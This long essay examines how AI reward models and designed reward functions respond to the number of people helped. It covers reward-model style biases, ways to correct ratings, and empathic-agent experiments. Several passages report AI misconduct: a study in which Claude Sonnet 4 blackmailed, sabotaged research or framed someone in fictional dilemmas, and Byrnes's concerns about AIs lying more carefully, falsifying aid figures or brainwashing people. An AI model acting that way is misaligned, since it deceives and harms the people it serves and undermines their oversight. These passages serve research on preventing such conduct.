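One model describes a person as a combination of a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions. The donors who gave $6 to feed eight children and $6 to feed eighty saw different numbers but gave the same amount, so their giving has several possible explanations. They may want as many children as possible to eat, but fail to take in the number. They may want to give about $6 to a good cause, and act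 on that perfectly. They may have no wants at all and give out of habit. They may even want children to go hungry, but plan so badly that they feed them by mistake.

All these explanations predict the same $6. Watching the donors for longer would not show which one is right, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. Any reward can produce any behaviour when paired with some planner. An AI that doesn't know the reward therefore cannot protect itself by acting cautiously. Whatever it does, its loss under some possible reward is at least half the largest loss it could incur.

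Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Here simplicity favours the wrong ones. "They want exactly what they do" is a very short theory once one has a description of what they do. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds almost nothing to a theory's length, so the inept child-haters are about as simple as the well-meaning donors. A sensible account has to be longer, because it must specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. For instance, irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account would have to say why. (Armstrong and Mindermann prove their results about the absurd theories, given a reasonable programming language in which to measure length. That the sensible account is longer is a conjecture, which they support by argument.)

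They conclude that anyone inferring values needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake. Observation cannot supply these. One example is "Helping more people is better when the cost is the same", under which the second $6 is an error. People constantly make such assumptions about one another and often agree on them. But a developer who corrects for scope insensitivity is taking an ethical position, one that Taurek would reject, and can't present it as a finding from the ratings.

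Fitting a Bradley–Terry model assumes that raters' mistakes are random. More data cancels out random mistakes but not shared ones. The 60% preference for the vivid plan has a margin of error of about ten percentage points with 100 raters and about one point with 10,000, so the engineers become surer of a reward that is still wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman in which systematic mistakes distorted any inference that treated them as noise. They also cite work by Milli and colleagues in which a wrong model of human reward led to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

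Assuming that raters have a specific bias, rather than that their errors are random, helps only if they actually have that bias. Engineers who believed that their raters compress numbers logarithmically could undo the compression by exponentiating the learned reward, since exp(ln *N*) is *N*. But suppose the raters were more reliable than the engineers thought, and 99% of them rather than 91% chose ten lives over one. The learned reward would then be about 2 ln *N*, and exponentiating it would give *N*², so saving a hundred people would count ten thousand times as much as saving one.

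Some programs try to learn the bias along with the values. Evans and colleagues did this for short-sighted planning and impatience. A more general method, under review when Armstrong and Mindermann wrote, starts by assuming that a person's mistakes are nearly random and then adapts to the systematic ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a promising first try. It still starts by assuming that people are close to rational, and that assumption is in doubt when someone offers the same sum for eight children as for eighty.

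### Which answers reward models favour

Reward models may also learn preferences that their raters never had. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features of style: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, a language model wrote two versions of an answer to each of 100 requests, meant to differ only in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of four open reward models and three language models acting as judges.

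The models disagreed with the human majority on about 39% of pairs. Reward models disagreed with it most often on jargon and vagueness, in more than half of pairs. On average, people slightly disliked the five features (a correlation of −0.12 between a feature and being chosen), while a reward model moderately favoured them (+0.36).

The training data partly explains this. In a sample of that data, when only one of two answers used a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. A reward model can exploit even a slight preference like the one for jargon.

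In the vagueness test, reward models favoured vague answers far more than people did, which is the opposite of what the research on charity appeals might suggest. In the paper's illustration, a specific answer explains that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes, while a vague one says that exercise helps with weight, supports health and enhances well-being. Most of the test used questions about language technology, so the result is weak evidence about how reward models would treat details like Amina's age and photograph. The models' training data also included a collection designed to remove biases from evaluators, by researchers who had identified an excessive preference for concrete answers. That collection may have pushed these models too far in the opposite direction.

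Flattery is the feature closest to warmth. Language models acting as judges chose the flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people and reward models chose it about 50% of the time. But a flattering answer praises the user's question as insightful, and an answer can be warm about a hungry child without doing that.

Other recent work has looked mostly at surface style. *BiasReducer* (2026) evaluates reward models for biases that include length, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence and hedging. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that every reward model it tested scored the styles of particular language models slightly higher or lower. This bias accounted for about 1% of the variation in answer rankings on average, and 4–16% for individual models. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) includes a warm and friendly tone, but treats it as a user preference that a reward model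 should be able to adapt to. That is reasonable for warmth in conversation, but it would be a poor way to treat warmth that decides which of two groups gets a vaccine.

None of this work measures how a reward model's score changes with the number of people helped. The closest evidence, the comparison of base and tuned LLaMA models, can't isolate the effect of ratings. A direct test would be easy, because an open reward model will score any text. A researcher could write one answer recommending a grant that feeds eight children, change "eight" to "eighty", then to "eight hundred", and plot the scores. A second set of answers could hold the number fed at eight and vary the number who are hungry, and a third could vary only whether one of the eight is named.

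### Correcting the comparisons

Raters already compare two answers side by side, and people usually respond to numbers when they compare. But both answers normally reply to the same request, about the same famine or the same patient, so the number of people helped may hardly differ. To correct scope insensitivity, developers would have to ask raters to compare answers that help different numbers of people, such as one that feeds eight children and one that feeds eighty for the same money. The polar bear study and the forced choices between one sick child and seven both suggest that most raters would favour the larger group. A reward model could learn from such pairs that helping eighty is better than helping eight, and apply this even though it scores each answer alone.

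Even if all raters agreed, their comparisons would teach the reward model only the order of the options, not how much better one is than another. Comparison can also distort judgement by drawing attention to whatever differs. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that list formatting predicted people's choices better in pairs built to isolate it than in ordinary training data, and that jargon predicted them less well. They suspect that isolating a feature makes raters notice it more. Similarly, comparing aid to a small refugee camp with aid to a large one, when both save the same number of people, might teach the reward model to count people the aid never reaches.

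Asking raters for exchange rates could show how much better they think one outcome is than another. A rater might say how many cured migraines would be as good as one life saved, or how likely a bigger rescue must be to match a smaller one that is certain. Suppose one plan saves 100 people for certain, and another saves either 1,000 people or just one. Someone who values lives in proportion to their number should think the plans equally good when the chance of saving 1,000 is about 10%. Someone who uses the square root should say 29%, and someone who uses the logarithm 67%. We can learn more about the shape of the curve from one such answer than from any number of unanimous choices.

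Answers to questions like these can vary enormously, as they did when Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked students how many lives a $10 million treatment must save. Answers about gambles also depend on attitudes to risk. A rater who counts every life equally but hates the thought of saving only one person may also answer 67%, and the reward model would record caution as numbness. Comparing gambles over lives with gambles over some other good might help separate caution from numbness, if people are equally cautious in both.

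Training on matched pairs, which differ in a single feature, is the correction with the most direct evidence. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, rewrote the losing answer to add it, and trained the reward models further on the new pairs. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on a standard test of reward models hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the models had not favoured those features more than people did.

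This overcorrection happens because the added feature only ever appears in the losing answer. If developers treated vividness the same way, the reward model would learn to penalise any answer that mentions a child by name, including a condolence letter. To teach it that vividness is irrelevant when choosing between plans, they should add vividness to the better plan as often as to the worse one. Preferences should split evenly in pairs that differ only in vividness, so that the model learns no bonus for it, and in pairs that differ only in the number of people at risk. In pairs that differ in the number of people helped, preferences should favour the larger number.

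It is hard to write a pair of passages that differ in only one feature. Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, built 1,000 pairs of short passages about animals and trained small language models on one side or the other of each contrast. In an early analysis, moral vocabulary seemed to have a strong effect, but the passages that used it also contained more words about animal welfare. The effect almost vanished when the researchers matched the vocabulary. In their pairs on the severity of harm, one trapped animal is bleeding from deep cuts and the other is resting comfortably. A reward model should favour rescuing the bleeding animal, so training it to be indifferent would damage it.

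Developers could also check whether a rater's answers are consistent across scales. They could ask the rater to value rescuing ten people, then a thousand, then a hundred thousand, or to judge the same death toll stated per day and per year. These checks would test whether grouping and units alter the rater's judgements, as they did in the studies of war deaths and kindergarten presents.

Consistent answers can still be insensitive to the number of lives at stake. The imaginary raters with logarithmic values would pass any consistency test, since 91% prefer ten lives to one, 91% prefer a hundred to ten, and 99% prefer a hundred to one, as the Bradley–Terry formula requires. Someone who always tossed a coin would also pass. Voorhoeve might fail, because he thinks adding a third option can justifiably change the choice between the other two. A rater who discovers an inconsistency can remove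 it by caring less about the small group, so developers should look at which answer people change.

A slower way to get better ratings is to collect them after people have read the arguments, discussed them and reconsidered. This is meant to correct for quick reactions to a photograph, and Bloom would presumably approve. It looks risky because the original lesson about Rokia only reduced gifts to her, though the replication cast doubt on that result. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that when Slovic and Tversky argued for one side of a well-known puzzle about rational choice, some participants changed their minds about what was rational. Even the order of survey questions can alter how people describe their own values. A rater's considered judgement therefore depends partly on who presents the arguments and in what order. Developers could vary both at random and keep the judgements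 that stay the same, but this would make each rating much more expensive, and people who agree to hours of moral argument may not be representative of everyone else.

### Teaching the reasons

Better comparisons change which answer a model learns to prefer. Developers can also train the model on text that explains why that answer is better. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches at the AI company Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, though they were trying to prevent misconduct and did not study how models respond to the number of people affected. Their tests gave a model a fictional dilemma in which it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

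The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI facing very similar temptations and resisting them. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%. They then generated new examples with an added instruction to think about ethics, and deleted the instruction before training. The AI in these examples also behaved well, but it was more likely to explain its values. Training on them reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, though the instruction probably changed the examples in other ways too, so the explanations may not account for the whole drop. Selecting examples by the score of Anthropic's preference model worked worse than selecting them by whether the AI had resisted. Kutasov and colleagues think the preference model judged behaviour in such situations poorly, which is a reason to be wary of using one reward model to clean the data for another.

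A much smaller set of examples, in which a user faces the ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, did even better. Three million tokens of this advice (a token is a word or part of one) worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test, and the resulting model did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. The quality of the explanations also mattered. Misbehaviour was about 1% when Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), and 19% when the researchers skipped that step.

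A similar set of examples could teach a model how to weigh numbers. A foundation officer might ask whether to pay for one photographed child's operation or for vaccines that would save forty children, and the answer would explain why it matters how many children are helped but not how many remain at risk. The comparison by Kutasov and colleagues suggests that examples with such explanations would work better than examples in which the model simply picks the forty. Researchers would need to test this on decisions unlike the training examples, such as how to schedule ambulances or where to fix a dangerous road.

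Written principles can also settle questions that examples leave open. A model that has seen many choices of five lives over one could have learned to add up every benefit, to add only serious claims, or to break ties in favour of the larger group. Nobody could tell which until they asked it to weigh a million headaches against one life. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of the models' values before giving them the usual examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical examples could learn different values, depending on which specification they had read about. The documents therefore serve partly as a normative assumption, one that people can read and object to.

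Training a model on documents that encourage concern for one group can also increase its concern for others. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) describes training a small Llama model on a few thousand synthetic reports that presented attention to animal welfare as part of competent work. The reports never mentioned compassion for humans, but models trained on them showed more compassion towards people than models trained on similar documents about urban density. The difference remained after further training on unrelated material. However, the test of human compassion had only 15 questions, and the study did not correct for multiple comparisons.

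The concern for animals lasted less well. On a test of reasoning about animal welfare, the model trained on documents initially scored 77%, and one trained on questions and answers scored 40%. After training on 2,500 ordinary, unrelated examples, they scored 48% and 42%, and after 5,000, both scored 52%. The initial gap is hard to attribute to the form of the text, because the documents contained about 27 times as much relevant material. The model trained on documents also did better on sensitivity to scope, one of the test's 13 criteria. But that criterion combines preferring to prevent severe harms with preferring to help many animals, so the improvement may have had little to do with numbers.

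The style of the training documents also matters. In experiments by Brazilek and Dunn, passages with emotion words or severe harm left a small Llama model more favourable to animal welfare than matched passages without them did. Concrete sensory detail, such as claws scraping against a metal duct, had the opposite effect. A larger model responded in the same directions, but the effect of emotion words was no longer statistically clear. A vivid story typically contains both emotion and sensory detail, so it may not affect a model in training as it affects a human reader. Most of the passages also left the small Llama model less favourable to animal welfare than it had been before training on them.

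Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on documents about the constitution did survive a later stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises and receives rewards. However, that stage rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, whereas Brazilek and Tidmarsh followed their documents with general-purpose examples. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic about Anthropic's training as a whole, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model could therefore explain scope insensitivity correctly when a user asks about charity and still neglect the number of people affected when it plans a delivery route for medicines.

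Rewards used later in training can also counteract what a model learns from explanations. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their documents to stop a model from exploiting a reward that encourages bad behaviour. If the reward model still gives 0.41 for a named child, each further round of training will push the language model towards writing about one, regardless of what the documents taught it about the other forty.

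## Designing a prosocial reward that counts people

Engineers who write a reward instead of fitting one to ratings can decide how it depends on the number of people. They could start from the toy model of sympathy, in which a thought about suffering brings a reward of −(*A* × *C* × *D*), where *A* is arousal, *C* is how strongly the thought registers as being about a person, and *D* is believed distress. With the earlier figures, the thought of Amina brings −5.04 and the thought of 300,000 hungry people brings −0.42.

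### Adding people up

The most obvious repair is to compute the reward for each person and add the results:

*R* = −Σ(*A*ᵢ × *C*ᵢ × *D*ᵢ)

where *i* runs over everyone the agent believes to be affected. If the agent can't tell the members of a crowd apart, it can multiply the figure for one of them by the size of the crowd. The thought of the 300,000 then brings −126,000, so the crowd matters far more than Amina. But each member of it still counts for only a twelfth as much as she does, because arousal and recognition are still in the formula.

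The sum includes only people the agent represents. An agent with detailed records on fifty villagers but only a vague idea of who lives in the next valley might count only the fifty, so it also needs estimates for people it can't list. Summing only distress is more dangerous, because the total reaches its best possible value, zero, when nobody is left alive. Engineers would also have to count the good in people's lives.

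Some existing systems take an average instead. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained groups of two to twelve agents to play games that reward selfishness but go better for everyone if some agents make sacrifices. In one version, an agent's reward includes the average outcome of the others, so in a group of *N* each other agent has a weight of 1/(*N* − 1). Giving one other agent a benefit of 10 adds 10 to this average in a pair but about 0.9 in a group of twelve, although the recipient gains just as much.

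A reward averaged over the members of a group reproduces psychophysical numbing, because the value of each rescue falls as the group grows. Within a single group, the average does respond properly to the number helped, since helping eight others counts eight times as much as helping one. Averages keep the reward on a similar scale in groups of any size, so an engineer could easily choose one for convenience and introduce this distortion without noticing.

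### Who counts, and how much

Recognition does two jobs in the toy model. It determines whether the agent treats something as a person at all, and it scales how much that person's suffering matters. Someone the agent half recognises therefore suffers, as far as the reward is concerned, half as much. Engineers can separate the two by replacing *C* with a weight *w* that is 1 for every being that counts and 0 for everything else. They can then remove arousal as well, which leaves

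*R* = −Σ(*w*ᵢ × *D*ᵢ)

| Reward | Penalty for Amina's hunger | Penalty for 300,000 people's hunger | Weight of one person in the crowd, relative to Amina |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One thought at a time | 5.04 | 0.42 | 1/3,600,000 |
| Sum over people | 5.04 | 126,000 | 1/12 |
| Sum, with *w* in place of *C* | 5.6 | 630,000 | 3/8 |
| Sum, with arousal also removed | 7 | 2,100,000 | 1 |

Fixed weights require someone to decide in advance who counts. For an insect or a computer program, the weight could be the probability that it can suffer. But the agent must not learn the weights from its own reward, because it could then easily increase that reward by lowering the weight of someone who is suffering instead of helping them. If the engineers set the weights, any mistake will remain until they correct it.

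An agent also needs arousal more than the table suggests. In Byrnes's account, arousal tracks how much seems to be at stake, and an agent should stop whatever it is doing when it sees a child face down in a pool. The agent could use arousal to choose what to think about next but not to judge how much someone matters. It would then overlook people who never raise its arousal, so it would also have to check on them at regular intervals or at random.

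### Scoring the world instead of the thought

These repairs strengthen an existing incentive to avoid thinking about the crowd. If thinking about it gives a reward of −2.1 million, switching to a neutral thought raises the reward by 2.1 million. In the comments on *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes compares sympathy to finding litter in a park. He might pick up a single piece that bothered him, but if there were a dumpster's worth, he would go to another part of the park.

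An agent gains nothing by leaving if the reward depends on its estimate of how the world is going, whether or not it is thinking about the people concerned:

*R*ₜ = *W*ₜ − *W*ₜ₋₁

where *W*ₜ is the agent's estimate, at time *t*, of everyone's total welfare. Changing the subject leaves *W* as it was and so earns zero.

The agent also gains nothing by refusing to read bad news. Suppose an unopened report is equally likely to describe a famine affecting 1,000 people or no hunger at all. If each hungry person counts as −1, the agent's estimate before opening the report is −500. Opening it moves the estimate to −1,000 or to 0, a loss or a gain of 500, so the average change is zero. If the agent could then feed 900 of the hungry, opening the report would gain it 450 on average.

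This works only if the agent's beliefs are accurate on average. If it puts the chance of famine at 20% when the true chance is 50%, its estimate starts at −200, and opening a report lowers its reward by an average of 300 before any aid. After enough reports that it can do little about, it would learn not to open them.

Training must not make the agent's beliefs more optimistic, either. If the process that increases reward can also adjust them, the agent can learn to believe that everyone is fine. Mohamed and colleagues guard against the most direct form of this. Each of their agents learns to predict its own rewards, then applies the same predictor to what it sees happen to others. The social part of the agent's reward cannot adjust the predictor.

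In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes argues against basing an AI's reward on outside measurements of the world instead of the AI's own beliefs. When lies are detected from outside, punishing an AI for lying is the same as punishing it for getting caught, so it may learn to lie more carefully. Similarly, an AI that distributes aid and is scored on the hunger figures districts report would do as well by falsifying the figures as by delivering food. If the score came from its own beliefs, forging the figures would not help, because it would know that people were still hungry.

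Forecasts of future earnings can make such a reward work better or worse. In Clean Up, one of the games Mohamed and colleagues used, agents earn a point for each apple they eat. Apples stop growing when waste fills a river, but cleaning the river earns no points. Some agents had a reward that penalised inequality in recent earnings. To them, an agent that had just eaten seemed far ahead of one that was cleaning, even though apples would soon grow for the cleaner. When the penalty for being ahead was strong, agents stopped eating. Adding a forecast of what each agent could expect to earn doubled the group's harvest. But when agents could see only the area around them, the forecast made cooperation collapse, and removing it partly restored cooperation.

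### Keeping the figures apart

A single feeling of urgency blends how many people an act would help, how much each would gain and how likely it is to work. An agent can keep these as separate estimates and multiply them only at the end:

value of an act = *p* × *n* × *g*

where *p* is the probability of success, *n* the number helped and *g* the gain to each. A certain rescue of 10 people is worth 10*g*, and a 1% chance of rescuing 2,000 is worth 20*g*. The number at risk does not appear, so it matters only if it changes one of the other figures.

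Separate figures are also easier to check, since a supervisor can ask where the 2,000 came from. But the agent needs an estimate even when nobody has a good one, and anyone who can supply a false estimate can change what the agent does.

### One large gain or a thousand small ones

Multiplying *n* by *g* assumes that gains add up, but there are other ways to combine them. Suppose everyone's welfare lies on a scale from 0 to 100. An agent can raise one badly off person from 10 to 60, or raise each of 1,000 comfortable people from 80 to 80.1.

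| Rule | Value of the one large gain | Value of the 1,000 small gains | Small gains needed for a tie |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain total | 50 | 100 | 500 |
| Sum of square roots (favours the worst off) | 4.6 | 5.6 | about 820 |
| Product of welfare levels | × 6 | × 3.5 | about 1,430 |
| Total with a ceiling of 1,000 | 48.8 | 95.2 | 500 |

The square root gives more weight to gains that start from a low level, but not enough to change the choice here. The product changes it, because multiplying one person's welfare by six raises the product more than multiplying the welfare of each of a thousand people by 1.00125. Under every rule, enough small gains outweigh one large gain. Engineers who agreed with Voorhoeve that some claims are too weak to compete would need an extra step to exclude those claims.

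The last row uses *M*(1 − exp(−*T*/*M*)), where *T* is the total gain and *M* is the ceiling. When outcomes are certain, this formula ranks them exactly as the plain total does, because it always rises with *T*. The ceiling affects only how the agent handles risk and how it weighs people's welfare against its other goals.

Choosing between a total and a product can change which group of trained agents scores higher. In Clean Up, five agents that each valued the others' average reward collected 1,530 apples in total, but the poorest ended with none and did much of the cleaning. A group that used estimates, forecasts and a penalty for inequality collected 1,353, and its poorest member got about 250. Mohamed and colleagues report that a score based on the product of the agents' returns was 70 for the first group and 270 for the second.

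However, a product is zero if any one person's welfare is zero, no matter how everyone else fares, so results depend on where the scale starts. Mohamed and colleagues add a constant to each return to avoid this problem. A high score also doesn't prove concern for others. In a third game, Commons Harvest, agents whose reward took no account of anyone else scored highest.

### Small chances of enormous numbers

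Under strict proportionality, a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can outweigh a certain loss. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a mugger who has forgotten his weapon, so he offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life, supplied by magic, in return for his wallet. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth about one happy day to Pascal, and the offer is worth 100 on average, so he hands over the wallet.

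*Fanaticism* is the view that a tiny chance of a large enough benefit can be better than any modest benefit that is certain. Hayden Wilkinson defends it in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), partly by pointing out how hard this absurd-sounding view is to reject. Suppose an agent can save one person for certain, but can trade that for a 99% chance of saving ten, then trade again for 99% of that chance of saving a hundred, and so on. Each trade looks good, but after 459 of them the agent has less than a 1% chance of saving anybody. Someone who objects to this outcome must refuse one of the trades, giving up a tenfold increase in lives saved for a slightly better chance of saving anyone.

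An AI that dealt with the public would face more ordinary lies than those in the mugging thought experiment. A fundraiser who can feed eight children could write "eighty" and ask for ten times as much. The scope-insensitive donors in the charity letters example would give $6 either way, so the fundraiser would gain nothing by lying to them about the number. Neglecting numbers therefore gives an agent some protection, though people who fake distress convincingly can still exploit its sympathy. Making the agent count people shifts the incentive from faking distress toward inflating numbers.

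One defence against exaggerated claims is to make the agent's initial trust fall in proportion to the size of the claim. If a promise to help ten times as many people starts out ten times less credible, exaggerating the number gains nothing. The agent can still act on large numbers, but it needs stronger evidence for them, which a vaccination programme is more likely to provide than a stranger's email.

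Digital minds would be harder to deal with, because the extra individuals might be real. Suppose that feeding a person costs $2 a day and running a digital mind costs one cent. A budget of $1,000 a day would support 500 people or 100,000 digital minds. If the agent thought there was a 1% chance that these minds could benefit as much as people do, it would count them as 1,000 people and spend the money on running them instead of feeding the 500. Anyone could then get more of its budget by making more copies.

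Engineers could give all programs a weight of zero, but if some programs can suffer, the agent would ignore their suffering no matter how many of them there are. Engineers could instead have the agent count only minds that will exist whatever it does. The agent would then have no reason to create copies, but it would still have to respond to copies that other people had made.

### A ceiling chosen on purpose

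A limit on the total would stop the mugger. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes such a limit for a different purpose, to make an AI with bad goals less inclined to seize power. The AI would value its own resources according to

*u*(*w*) = 1 − exp(−*αw*)

where *w* is its wealth in dollars and *α* sets how quickly the curve flattens. With *α* at 0.01, no fortune is worth more than 1, and $394 is already worth about 0.98. The AI would therefore prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of owning the universe, and people could buy its cooperation cheaply.

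The same curve would be monstrous if it applied to lives, because an AI with that *α* would prefer a 51% chance of saving 394 people to a 50% chance of saving everyone on Earth. Engineers can't easily limit the curve to money. If an AI wants money so that it can save lives, and each life costs about the same to save, then caring little about its second thousand dollars means caring little about the lives that money would save.

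A much higher ceiling avoids most of the damage. If *M* is 100 billion people, saving all 8 billion people alive counts as saving 7.7 billion, or 96% of the proportional value. At the odds Pascal gave the mugger, an offer to save 1,000 quadrillion people would be worth at most a hundred-thousandth of a life, compared with 100 lives under strict proportionality. In Wilkinson's series of trades, the agent would accept the first twelve and refuse the thirteenth, which goes from a trillion people to ten trillion.

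Threats would still be a problem. Forethought's AI can lose no more than everything it has, but other people's welfare has no such floor. On this curve the penalty for losses grows exponentially, so a mugger who threatened to torture enough people would have even more power over the agent than under strict proportionality. The limit has to apply in both directions, as it does with *M* × tanh(*T*/*M*), a curve that is almost straight near zero and flattens out at *M* and −*M*. But that formula loses an advantage of Forethought's exponential curve, which makes the agent's choices between gambles independent of how well off everyone else already is.

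Even a perfectly designed ceiling on reward may not make an agent moderate, because an agent that has almost reached the ceiling can still take extreme actions to become slightly more certain of reaching it.

The toy model's reward also has a ceiling, but the second child is enough to reach it. Who counts would then depend on whom the agent noticed first, and nobody would have chosen the limit or necessarily know where it was. A deliberate ceiling applies after the agent has added everyone up, treats them all alike and can be set far above the stakes of any real decision. Engineers can also state and test it. A deliberate ceiling becomes a defect if ordinary choices come near it, as they would with *M* at 100.

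### Byrnes's counterweight

A reward that counts everybody's happiness could still lead an AI to drug everybody. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes addresses this with a second signal called *Approval Reward*. It comes from the same proposed circuit as Sympathy Reward, in the special case where the other person is thinking about you. It is rewarding when a friend thinks well of you, and faintly rewarding to imagine that they would. Byrnes thinks people imagine this perhaps 10,000 times a day, and that Approval Reward grows into pride, a self-image and respect for other people's wishes.

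These motives concern how a person acts as well as how things turn out. Someone who is proud of being honest will feel some reluctance to lie, even for a good cause. An AI with both signals might want people to be happy but refuse to be the sort of agent that straps them to tables to make them happy.

However, approval does not make an agent consider how many people it helps, and could teach it not to. If the people it admires praise the rescue of one photographed child more warmly than vaccinations for forty, it will learn to prefer the rescue. Byrnes notes that engineers could choose whose approval the AI seeks, so they could pick people who take numbers seriously. But he expects that an AI can learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest, and presumably it can also learn to seem to care about numbers more easily than to care about them.

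Byrnes has more hope for pride that grows out of something the AI already likes. A man who loves wine may come to admire connoisseurs and then take pride in being one. Similarly, Byrnes suggests, an AI with a built-in dislike of confusion could come to take pride in honesty and clear thinking. That pride might help it count people properly, though he doesn't make this connection.

Counting people also upsets the balance between sympathy and approval. Suppose that forcing a treatment on someone who has refused it raises that person's welfare by 1, and that the thought of others' disapproval lowers the AI's reward by 10. The AI will leave one unwilling patient alone but treat eleven by force, because sympathy grows with the number of patients and disapproval doesn't. A ceiling on sympathy high enough to leave ordinary rescues unaffected would be far too high to prevent this. The penalty for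 using force would also have to grow with the number of people, or the AI would need an absolute rule against force.

Byrnes also worries that approval keeps people decent partly because they fear being caught. That fear would not restrain a far more powerful AI, which could even brainwash people into admiring it. But he observes that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and nobody tries to manipulate a cartoon character. He concludes that some such motives would survive a great imbalance of power, but only under the right conditions. In the comments on *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he says he has "strong concerns" that Approval Reward won't work on a human-level AI, though he has no proof that it can't.

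Both signals require engineers to find the AI's concepts of human emotion so that the reward can respond to them. One option is for the AI to have emotions of its own and learn to recognise them in others, as Byrnes thinks people do. Engineers could also try to build the concepts by hand, but he thinks this is probably incoherent. He leans towards letting the AI watch a lot of video, then having engineers search for the concepts it has formed and label them.

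Engineers who train an AI on labelled examples face a dilemma. If they keep training it on new ones, the AI will eventually reach situations where the labels no longer match what the engineers meant. If they stop, the AI's understanding will keep changing until the old labels mean something else. For example, an AI that learned its concept of suffering from videos of people might later have to decide, without a label, whether a digital mind can suffer. Byrnes thinks that if engineers have to choose, they should mostly keep updating, as human societies do.

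Engineers can also choose which beings trigger the AI's concern. Byrnes is inclined to tune the detectors to people and leave animals out, since most people want animals treated well when that requires no sacrifice, and an AI that cares about people would act on that. This keeps the AI from spending large sums on teddy bears, but it also means that a billion hens would matter only as much as people wanted them to. In the tractor game, most models that readily spared animals when the briefing mentioned morality drove over them when the briefing left morality out, which suggests that indirect concern can be fragile.

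Byrnes would also lock the setting that marks others as friends or enemies, so that the AI treats everyone as a friend. An AI without spite could still oppose bullies out of sympathy for their victims. He is less sure that such an AI could understand spite in others.

### What trained agents have done

Researchers have already built simple agents with empathic rewards. In an early example, *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019), an agent imagines changing places with another and uses its own past experience to judge how good that would be. A selfishness setting determines how much weight the agent gives this judgment. At 1, the agent is an ordinary self-interested learner, and near 0, it pursues only what it believes to be the other's reward.

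Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested whether knowing about another's need is enough. One agent could fetch food and either eat it or carry it to a partner who had no access to any. An episode ended if either agent's energy went too far out of range. The first agent had to infer its partner's energy from a simulated facial expression, which it learned to read by studying its own. Some agents merely received this information. Others had a reward that depended on

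*D* = *D*(self) + 0.5 × *D*(partner)

where *D* measures how far an agent's energy is from its ideal level. The reward was the fall in *D* from one step to the next.

The pair lasted about 350 steps when the agent only knew about its partner's need, about 2,100 when its reward included the partner, and 2,600 to 2,800 when it had both. When an agent with both had not learned to read expressions, its beliefs about the need were inaccurate and the pair lasted only 1,100 to 1,200 steps.

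*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) reports the same contrast between understanding and concern. Pairs of agents that could model each other but gave no weight to each other's welfare kept betraying each other, while pairs that gave it some weight, which the researchers set themselves, came to cooperate.

In these two experiments, each agent had a single partner to care about. Mohamed and colleagues tested the largest groups, with up to twelve agents in a game called Escape Room. At least half of the agents must pull a lever, losing 1 each, before the others can leave and earn 10. With five agents, the best possible total is 17, because three pull the lever and two escape. Agents that valued the others' average outcome, and used it to weight their learning updates, reached 93% of the best total in groups of five, 69% in groups of ten and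 none of it in groups of twelve.

The researchers attribute this decline to the averaging. But some of their other designs, including one that penalised inequality and used averages, still reached the best total with twelve agents. They had tuned every design separately for each group size, and they warn that settings that work at one size may fail at another. An AI that moved between villages and countries could not count on being retuned each time.

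Their agents were also poor at judging how much others gained. In a version of Clean Up, two of the five agents got twice as much reward from each apple. No group gave those two more apples, even when its members could observe everyone's true rewards.

None of these experiments tests scope sensitivity directly. A bigger group in Escape Room has more agents who can benefit, but it also needs more of them to accept a loss. Twelve is also far fewer than the 300,000 in the toy example, and no agent in these studies could choose between helping one and helping a thousand for the same sacrifice.

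### A test in two parts

A direct test could measure the most an agent will give up to help. This might be fuel in a simulation, or a share of the budget for a language model advising a foundation. The researcher increases the amount until the agent declines, without a low maximum like the $5 limit that made some of Raiyan's results hard to interpret.

The first part holds the stakes fixed and varies vividness. In every version, the agent can save ten people from the same harm with certainty. One version gives only the number of people, while others add names, photographs, a life story or a nearby location. The researcher divides the most the agent will give up for a vivid version by the most it will give up for the plain one, and the ratio should be 1. The added details must not suggest that the people are in greater need, so it helps to ask the agent separately how badly off they are and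 discard any versions where its answers differ.

The second part uses only plain descriptions and varies the number helped from one to 10,000, with a million people at risk throughout. The result is a slope:

*b* = log(ratio of prices) / log(ratio of numbers helped)

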